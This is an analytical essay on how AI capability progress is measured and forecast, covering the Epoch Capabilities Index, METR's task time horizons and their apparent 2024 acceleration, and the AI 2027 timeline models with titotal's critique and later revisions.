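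The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes both for its published index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch treats the index as an interval scale. It calls the scale linear, says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and interprets a steeper slope as faster progress.

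The word "impressive" does not fit Ho and colleagues' own results well. They estimate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest this may be because so many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also warn that the estimates for older models rest on little data.

### How the assumed curve sets the intervals

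Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve for σ because it is simple and benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape. Another candidate is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The table converts three improvements on the example benchmark into units of capability, using the logistic curve and a straight line with the same slope at 50%.

| Change in score | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
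| 50% to 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% to 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 90% to 99% | 1.20 | 0.18 |

The two curves are similar in the middle but differ near the top. Going from 90% to 99% is a bigger advance than going from 60% to 90% on the logistic curve, but less than a third as big on the straight line. Ho and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve to their data and found that they predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the data don't show which intervals are right.

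The choice of curve affects the gap between two particular models more than the overall trend, because most models have middling scores on some benchmark, and there the choice makes little difference. Critics of the index accept this and point out that plotting each model's rank instead of its index value gives a similar chart. But ranks don't have equal units, so the similarity gives little reason to think that equal intervals on the index represent equal differences in capability.

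A change of variables exposes a more basic problem. Let S = e^C and T = e^D. The formula then becomes

score = S^α/(S^α + T^α)

and every predicted score is exactly the same as before. The best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year between 2023 and 2025, which means that S grew by 73% a year. The same scores therefore support steady progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other, just as chess results can be expressed either as Elo ratings or as odds. Nothing in the scores shows whether C or S is proportional to capability.

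Critics also object that the formula gives every benchmark the same curve, only stretched or shifted. They see no reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all respond to capability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own S-shaped curve, the scores would still rank the models but would no longer determine how far apart they are.

The index also compresses a model's abilities into one number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. High scores also do not necessarily carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

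### How METR measures a time horizon

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that the index is an abstract number, with no human score for comparison and no value that corresponds to human-level AI. METR's measure is narrower but uses time, a familiar unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR made the estimates it published until spring 2026.

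METR starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a program that scores the result. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do it as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. About four people typically try each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and for 29% of the tasks METR lacks usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

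Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR checks the successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the system's results, which gives its probability of success, p, on a task that takes people time t:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is 50% when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

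Suppose a system has a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.6. Its chance of success on a 4-hour task, one doubling above its horizon, is σ(−0.6), or 35%. On a 1-hour task it is 65%. The success probability p reaches 0.8 when β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or 1.39, so the system's 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 2 hours, or about 24 minutes. A system with a 2-hour horizon may therefore be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

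A horizon of 2 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and success on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

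### From a seven-month to a four-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues (2025) reported the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months for six years, and argued that even a tenfold error in the measurements would not change the broad forecast. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so such an error would move the date for reaching any task length by about 23 months.

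Errors that grow or shrink along the scale are more serious, because they change the slope. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared the original task set with a larger one. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double on each. METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row of the last column combines old and new estimates.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
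|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

When METR revised its tasks, the estimated doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 fell by a fifth. The measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the revised set is better, but says it probably measures a slightly different quantity. The data on how long people take were also weakest for the longest tasks, which mattered most for measuring the newest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take them 8 hours or more.

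The best models could soon do almost all of the revised tasks as well, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated. When models fail few tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects on their estimated horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

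METR published a longer and more varied set of tests on 20 November. In the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the best models is doubling every 3.6 months.

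That is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January data, had calculated the same rate and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November. The result also counts against Ge, Bastani and Bastani's model with two S-curves, which flattens after July 2026, but this is not a clean out-of-sample test because the tasks changed.

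The new tests included work that requires judgement, and the models did badly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

METR had been warning for some time against reading its chart as a forecast of automation. Its human testers come to each task without background knowledge, so an 8-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an employee who knows the project. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check, and AI systems do worse on messy tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests on it. METR expects horizons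 in different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

### One set of results, two kinds of growth

Critics argued in 2026 that the steep curve of time horizons and the straight line of the Epoch index largely show the same trend on different vertical axes. METR's formula is the Epoch formula with log₂ h in place of capability (C) and log₂ t in place of difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each additional unit of C multiplies the horizon by about 40, so linear growth in C corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon measured in hours.

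The logarithm of the horizon also closely follows the percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points, and the design of the test largely explains this number. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the range of the original tasks as 1 second to 16 hours, which is nearly 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each would contain about 6% of them, and a system that mastered tasks twice as long would gain about 6 points. So the time horizon is partly a percentage score of the kind Vaintrob distrusts, though one tied to task lengths.

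This doesn't make exponential growth automatic, since the percentage could have levelled off, and the horizon with it. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, and they don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. The critics are asking what that growth implies about capability.

Critics suggest that the time a person needs may rise exponentially as a task gets harder. Someone who knows the multiplication table can answer a problem from it at once, a child needs perhaps a minute to work it out, and an amateur could need weeks of study to solve a problem from a graduate exam. Psychologists find that completion times also tend to differ between people by multiples, with slow people taking two or five times as long as fast ones. METR found something similar when its own engineers completed tasks from maintaining its code about ten times faster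 than contractors did. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time people need, then an AI whose ability rises linearly will show an exponentially growing time horizon because of how human completion times scale.

The critics also consider what would follow if a model's time horizon were a literal amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, so this single update would have added 426 minutes, more capability than all previous AI research combined. Measured in doublings, the update added 1.3, compared with more than 6 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings matches most people's impression of the two models far better.

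### What can be said for hours

Read literally, the example proves less than it seems to, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in all its earlier history. If a company's revenue rises from $293 million to $719 million in a year, the increase is larger than the previous year's revenue, but that doesn't make dollars a bad unit. The original example refutes the claim that hours *are* capability, which METR doesn't make. It leaves open whether hours measure something else worth forecasting.

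Hours are a real unit of work that employers pay for. If an AI can do a job that would take a person twice as long, it may well be worth about twice as much, whatever this implies about its intelligence. On this view, the exponential growth in time horizons is growth in useful output. The argument is weakest where it moves from METR's tasks to real jobs. Many programmers changed how they worked when coding agents became reliable enough, around the end of 2025, but the time horizon stayed on its existing trend, so a forecaster could not have predicted the date of that change from the trend alone.

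A second defence is that the pattern extends beyond software. METR estimated horizons for other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and using a computer, from less reliable data, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. This makes it unlikely that the growth is a quirk of 228 programming tasks. But it doesn't answer the critics, who attribute the growth to how long people take to do hard things, which would produce exponential growth in any field. The method also fails in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time people need for a task is a poor guide to AI success in understanding video, and a later study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

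In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from how often AI systems failed it, and compared it with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rises almost linearly with the *logarithm* of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. They also estimated an ability score for each AI system without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores nearly match the logarithms of METR's published horizons. This supports the critics' suggestion that doublings are the more natural unit of ability, at least for this kind of test. But the scores measure ability by the odds of completing METR's tasks, and a different unit could still be better for another purpose.

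A forecaster can still use the horizon trend to predict how long a programming task AI will handle next year. The trend tracks this directly and has held up well since 2025. The problem is using the steepness of the curve as evidence that AI in general is improving at an ever greater rate. Even for the narrower use, Nguyen and Fithian caution that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising with the logarithm of time for tasks that take weeks or months, so a future doubling may be much easier or much harder than past ones.

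### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Gradual acceleration is weak evidence of anything, because changing the axis scale can turn a straight line into a smooth curve. A sudden bend is more informative, since a smooth change of scale cannot produce one. Both the Epoch index and the METR time horizon appear to bend in 2024.

Ho and colleagues found a break in the index in April 2024, when the best models' annual gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But their method also found accelerations in simulated data that contained none, in 38% of cases on average. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase at 90% and says it fits with a 40% acceleration in the METR horizon in October 2024. The table shows some of the index's leading models, with Epoch's uncertainty range for each.

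| Model | Released | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 127 | 118–131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 140–144 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 152–158 |

The top score hardly moved for a year during the slow period before the break. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, more than three times as long as any later model. The estimates for the early models are also very uncertain. But gains after early 2024 are about twice those of the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

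The most thorough study is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight growth curves to four measures. It repeatedly fitted each curve to earlier data and tested it on later models, mainly those of the next six months. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index built from maths benchmarks. For these three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to ordinary models and another to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact form of growth.

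Epoch attributes the acceleration to developers relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards it for right answers. This method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and these subjects dominate the three measures that accelerated. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, before Epoch's October date for the break in METR's data but after its April date for the break in the index. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that METR's faster trend began in about February or March 2024, and that several models without the new kind of reasoning already lie on it. Estimates of when METR's trend changed therefore differ by more than half a year,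 which makes them too imprecise to identify the cause by its timing.

### The case that the tests changed

The critics think the bend in the index's trend may come from a change in the benchmarks. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, most of them testing mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Developers were working on these abilities at the time, so adding the benchmarks may have weighted the index towards what the new models did best.

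The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Their slopes, the α in Epoch's formula, are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Tasks with many steps would have this effect, because a small gain in reliability on each step produces a larger gain on the whole task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time.

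The Epoch index formula estimates a slope for each benchmark and divides by it, so steep benchmarks should not distort the index by themselves. This correction works only if the estimated slopes are right. Epoch's fitting procedure penalises large values to keep the estimates stable, and without the penalty the newer benchmarks come out about twice as steep as the older ones. If the penalty makes steep benchmarks look flatter than they are, the index will overstate progress on them. The correction also depends on all benchmarks having the same shape of curve.

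The critics think METR's data also combines two different kinds of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks come from a set of very short ones, and most of the others come from a set of longer, multi-step ones. Progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the first set and start on the second. Opus 4.6 fails some of the short tasks, but changing those failures to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, which suggests that the two sets behave differently. The estimate falls because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

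If this account is right, the agreement between Epoch's and METR's measures is not independent confirmation, because both switched to multi-step tests at about the time models became good at them. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis cannot test this account because it gives all tasks the same slope.

Epoch's fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. The critics attribute it to WeirdML being a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, so no tests with steeper slopes entered the index partway through. Both explanations predict the straight line Epoch found. Epoch might also have missed a real break, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models.

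The maths index doesn't show which explanation is right either. It bends upwards, as Epoch's explanation predicts for a subject where computers can check the answers. But the critics' explanation also predicts a bend, because the index's only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the others.

On present evidence, there has probably been some real acceleration in mathematics and programming. It appears in three measures, it has a plausible mechanism, and METR's time horizon was still growing at the faster rate in November 2026 on a new set of tasks. The claim that progress doubled in speed is much less certain, because differences in slope between old and new tests could explain part of the increase. The critics also acknowledge that reasoning may really matter more at higher levels of ability, in which case it would be right for an index to give it more weight.

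Holding the tests fixed would distinguish between the explanations better than adding more indices. Researchers could score every model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, or build the index from benchmarks with similar slopes. They could also fit METR's short and long tasks separately and try other shapes for the curve. If the bend disappeared under these changes, the tests probably caused it. But recent models get nearly full marks on most old benchmarks, which leaves little room to detect their progress.

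Tests in other subjects would also help show whether reinforcement learning or the tests themselves caused the acceleration. If reinforcement learning caused it, it should be strongest where a program can check the answers and weak or absent in work that needs judgement, even when the tests there are new and sensitive. If the tests caused it, it should appear in any subject whose tests became more sensitive. METR's new judgement tasks are a start, but so far they show only that models are behind people. It will take several generations of models to show how fast they are catching up.

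## The AI 2027 timeline model and its critics

In April 2025, a few weeks after METR published its first time horizons, the AI Futures Project used them to date the turning point of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the story's supplement on dates, estimated when the leading AI company would build a *superhuman coder*. A company has one if it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers programming experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

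The supplement contains two models, called here the horizon model and the gaps model. Each runs thousands of simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges the forecasters chose. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also took part. The table shows the median dates, including an overall forecast that allows for factors outside the models.

| Forecaster | Horizon model | Gaps model | Overall |
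|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

### Extending the time horizon

The horizon model extends METR's trend until it reaches a length of task that the forecasters think only a superhuman coder could handle. It has six inputs, apart from the help that AI gives to research:

- **Starting horizon:** 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time.
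- **Required horizon:** 10 years of working time for Lifland and 1.5 months for Jurkovic. Lifland thought six months of real work would be enough, but METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so he raised the figure. His 80% range runs from one month to 1,200 years.
- **Doubling time:** 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. METR had found about 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.
- **Shape of growth:** Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to a faster "superexponential" curve and 10% to a slower one. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%.
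- **Cost and speed:** 4 more months to make the system cheap and fast enough.
- **Unreleased models:** 1.2 months subtracted, because companies have better models than the public does.

A working year is 2,000 hours, so Lifland's threshold is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would reach that threshold after 73 months, in 2031. It would reach Jurkovic's lower threshold after 9.9 doublings, or 45 months, around the start of 2029. The 2027 medians therefore depend on growth getting faster.

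### Doublings that keep getting shorter

On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, then 3.65 and 3.28, so the horizon goes from 15 minutes to 4 hours in about 15.5 months instead of 18. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. Solving for the horizon, H, after t months gives

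H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

Like von Foerster's population equation, this curve is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date, around January 2029. Its doubling times shrink much more slowly than in von Foerster's equation, where each doubling took about half as long as the last.

The end date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon when starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and from one of 15 nanoseconds.

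| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that starts 60 billion times further back arrives only eight months later.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland preferred the gaps model. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks on which METR had compared AI systems with people who worked for up to eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, and the forecasters first estimate when AI will reach 1.5, roughly what they expected from the best human. They then list what such a system would still lack and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

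| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed and number of engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
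| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch. Only the estimates for long tasks and for cost and speed rest on much data. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. Lifland's last row allows for such gaps, but nobody can measure their size before noticing them.

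Both models then move the forecast earlier by assuming that AI will speed up AI research. Lifland's median inputs make research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. Halfway there, the program uses the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The forecasters attribute half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which AI does not speed up in the models, so overall progress at that point is about twice as fast as in 2024. Without the assumed speedup, Lifland's median in the gaps model falls four years later.

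### titotal checks the code

That last calculation comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal read the forecast's code and worked out the equation for the superexponential curve, which the supplement had described only in words. For 2030, the equation gives a time horizon that is a complex number, because the curve reaches infinity before then.

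titotal accepted that a curve with an end date might still be a fair approximation over a few years, but wanted evidence for this one. The supplement gave no reason for choosing 10% and attached no uncertainty to it, although few inputs mattered more. With a 5% reduction the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and with 15% after 30. Lifland had already added uncertainty about this number in a May 2025 revision, which moved his medians to February 2029 in the horizon model and March 2030 in the gaps model. Most of that delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

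When run backwards, the April model implied that AI had slowed research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its normal speed, whereas Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped research up by 3 to 30%. The median superexponential curve also fit METR's earlier data poorly.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025, traced both failures to a bug. Lifland had meant to average only the part of the speed-up above 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 instead of 3.06. Correcting this moved the median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past well, while the exponential one now missed the three earliest points. The response called the good fit lucky, since the team had never run the model backwards before publishing it. It also advised against giving much weight to the oldest models,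 which METR had tested on a different kind of task.

### Write-up, code and a public graph

The supplement described fitting an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, and the curve reached the target score in 2026. titotal found that the program never used this result. It used ranges that the forecasters had typed in, and Jurkovic's most likely date was well before the fitted one. titotal first accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then withdrew the charge after finding the ranges in a table. The forecasters agreed that the write-up was unclear but defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment.

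The AI 2027 forecasters also defended choosing the S-curve's ceiling themselves. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, it landed close to the current AI score, as fitted ceilings often do. That result was implausible because people had already scored much higher on the same tasks. The forecasters' ceiling of 2.0 was more reasonable, but it assumed that AI would outperform the best humans, which was part of what the model was meant to forecast. They later dropped RE-Bench from the model, agreeing that it served little purpose.

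A graph on the AI 2027 website, which team members also shared on social media, didn't match the model. Its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and no version of the model had produced the curve. The graph also omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3 and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. The team apologized and later found that the graph's code didn't produce the curve they had intended either. They said the curve showed higher horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing new AI systems with it had understated their case. This may be true, but readers who saw new results fall near the curve had no way of knowing that the comparison didn't test the forecast.

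Even without these mistakes, METR's data couldn't have identified the right curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to the same 11 data points and could barely see a difference in fit. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In six stories that "arguably" fit the data, the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 authors liked this demonstration and said it would have suited their own blog.

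### Why the authors expect acceleration

Because the data offer so little support, the case for the superexponential curve rests on arguments about what longer tasks require. One argument in the supplement was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this would make past progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew it. Another was based on METR's faster trend since 2024, which both sides now regard as weak evidence because it could also be a temporary jump or a new constant rate.

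In their December reply, the authors gave more weight to superexponential growth than before. One reason was that a superintelligent AI would outperform people at tasks of every length. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of progress can produce this AI, the growth curve must become vertical at some point. They also imagined a human programmer sped up a hundredfold. If a single attempt at a task has a 2% chance of success, the fast programmer can make a hundred attempts and has an 87% chance that at least one will work.

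titotal had found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since a person given an astronomically long time could accomplish a great deal. The authors' definition largely answers this, because the AI only has to match what people can do and gets time in proportion. But the argument shows at most that growth must speed up eventually. It gives no reason to expect acceleration at 15 minutes, or at any particular rate. The authors acknowledge that growth might stay close to exponential until superintelligence is near, though they think this less likely.

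Their other argument is that later doublings should require less progress because they depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes skill at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which an AI can reuse once it has it. titotal thought later doublings might instead require more progress for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. An amateur with tutorials can often get through a week's job, but a year's project usually needs someone with experience.

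Neither side had a measurement of how hard year-long tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily in METR's tasks beyond 30 minutes, with no sign of the easing that the AI 2027 authors expect. Lifland, however, expects this easing to become substantial only for tasks that take weeks or months. He admits that his curve is therefore too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

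The far end of the curve is harder to defend. The horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, even before counting any help from AI research. Critics asked what could cause such a jump when a company could hardly gather new data and train a new model in that time. Most simulations stop before that point, but Lifland's range for the required horizon extended past 1,000 years.

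The AI 2027 team had a better answer about the starting point. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On their curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take 16 years to double it and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This removes the strange result in the table above, but it makes the forecast depend on measuring the current doubling time well. The supplement's range of 2.5 to 9 months for that doubling time means the horizon would become infinite in 25 to 90 months.

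### Is a flawed model better than none?

The corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 and said that corrections of this size were normal in a young field.

titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise, but did object to presenting them as rigorous research and to people basing life decisions on them. More equations made matters worse, in titotal's view, because each one added numbers that nobody could check. titotal offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

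The authors replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades, is making an assumption about how soon AI will change legal work, even if they never estimate a date. The authors compared their project to war games about Taiwan, which can't predict a war but may leave planners less surprised. They wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They also argued that if a model leaves out an important factor because the data are thin, forecasters will adjust for it by intuition afterwards, and nobody will be able to see the adjustment.

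*The practical value of flawed models* sides with AI 2027's authors on how to act, although its writer also distrusted the superexponential curve and set that curve's probability to about zero when trying the code. The essay argues that extreme uncertainty should include a real chance of very capable AI within our lifetimes, so people who prepare for it act more robustly than the many who do nothing. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the exchange as a way to make a wrong model less wrong.

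The nine-month bug supports the case for publishing the model, since titotal could find it only because the assumptions were written down as code. But putting judgments into a model doesn't turn them into evidence. Readers who saw probability curves and thousands of simulations could easily have supposed that more of the forecast came from data than did. The authors accepted part of this criticism and added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, by FutureSearch's forecasters, adds that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Their dates were several years later than Lifland's and Jurkovic's in the same gaps model.

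### The AI Futures Model

On 30 December 2025 the group replaced both models with one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestone is an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because it doesn't require thirty times the speed.

The new model measures progress in *effective compute*, the amount of computing needed to train an equally capable AI with the methods of a fixed reference year. Better algorithms and bigger computers both raise it. METR's trend now determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and separate forecasts of computing, staff and AI assistance determine when a company will have that much. In the median case, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% less progress than the last. If investment slows, forecast progress slows too, an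 effect that extrapolating the trend by date would miss.

Beyond the Automated Coder, the model tracks AI's *research taste*, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can do all AI research and perhaps reach superintelligence. The 2025 story assumed that after full automation each doubling of research speed would take about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, improvements in taste alone don't produce an explosion, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations.

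With Lifland's median inputs, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old horizon model's superexponential curve had given January 2027. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to smaller gains from AI assistance, and about a year each to revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments require. New evidence about AI accounted for less of the change than repairs to the model. Replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one would have delayed the Automated Coder in project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by another five years, to 2034.

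The dates soon moved back. The table shows each forecaster's overall median.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the last change mainly to faster progress on METR's tasks. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. AI Futures Project suggests that much of the remaining disagreement between the two men comes from different intuitions about how far coding agents are from replacing programmers.

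The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the progress variable again. Its authors had concluded that nobody knew which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They now gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. The wait is then

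5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

If current uplift is only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considered plausible, the wait is 44 months. Uplift is more clearly connected to replacing programmers than task length is, but it is harder to measure.

The update also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. The forecasters acknowledge that this may have biased them. Their dates became slightly earlier overall, and they clarified that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan, a new forecaster on the team, lowered the model's more confident figures to a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

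### The forecast in late 2026

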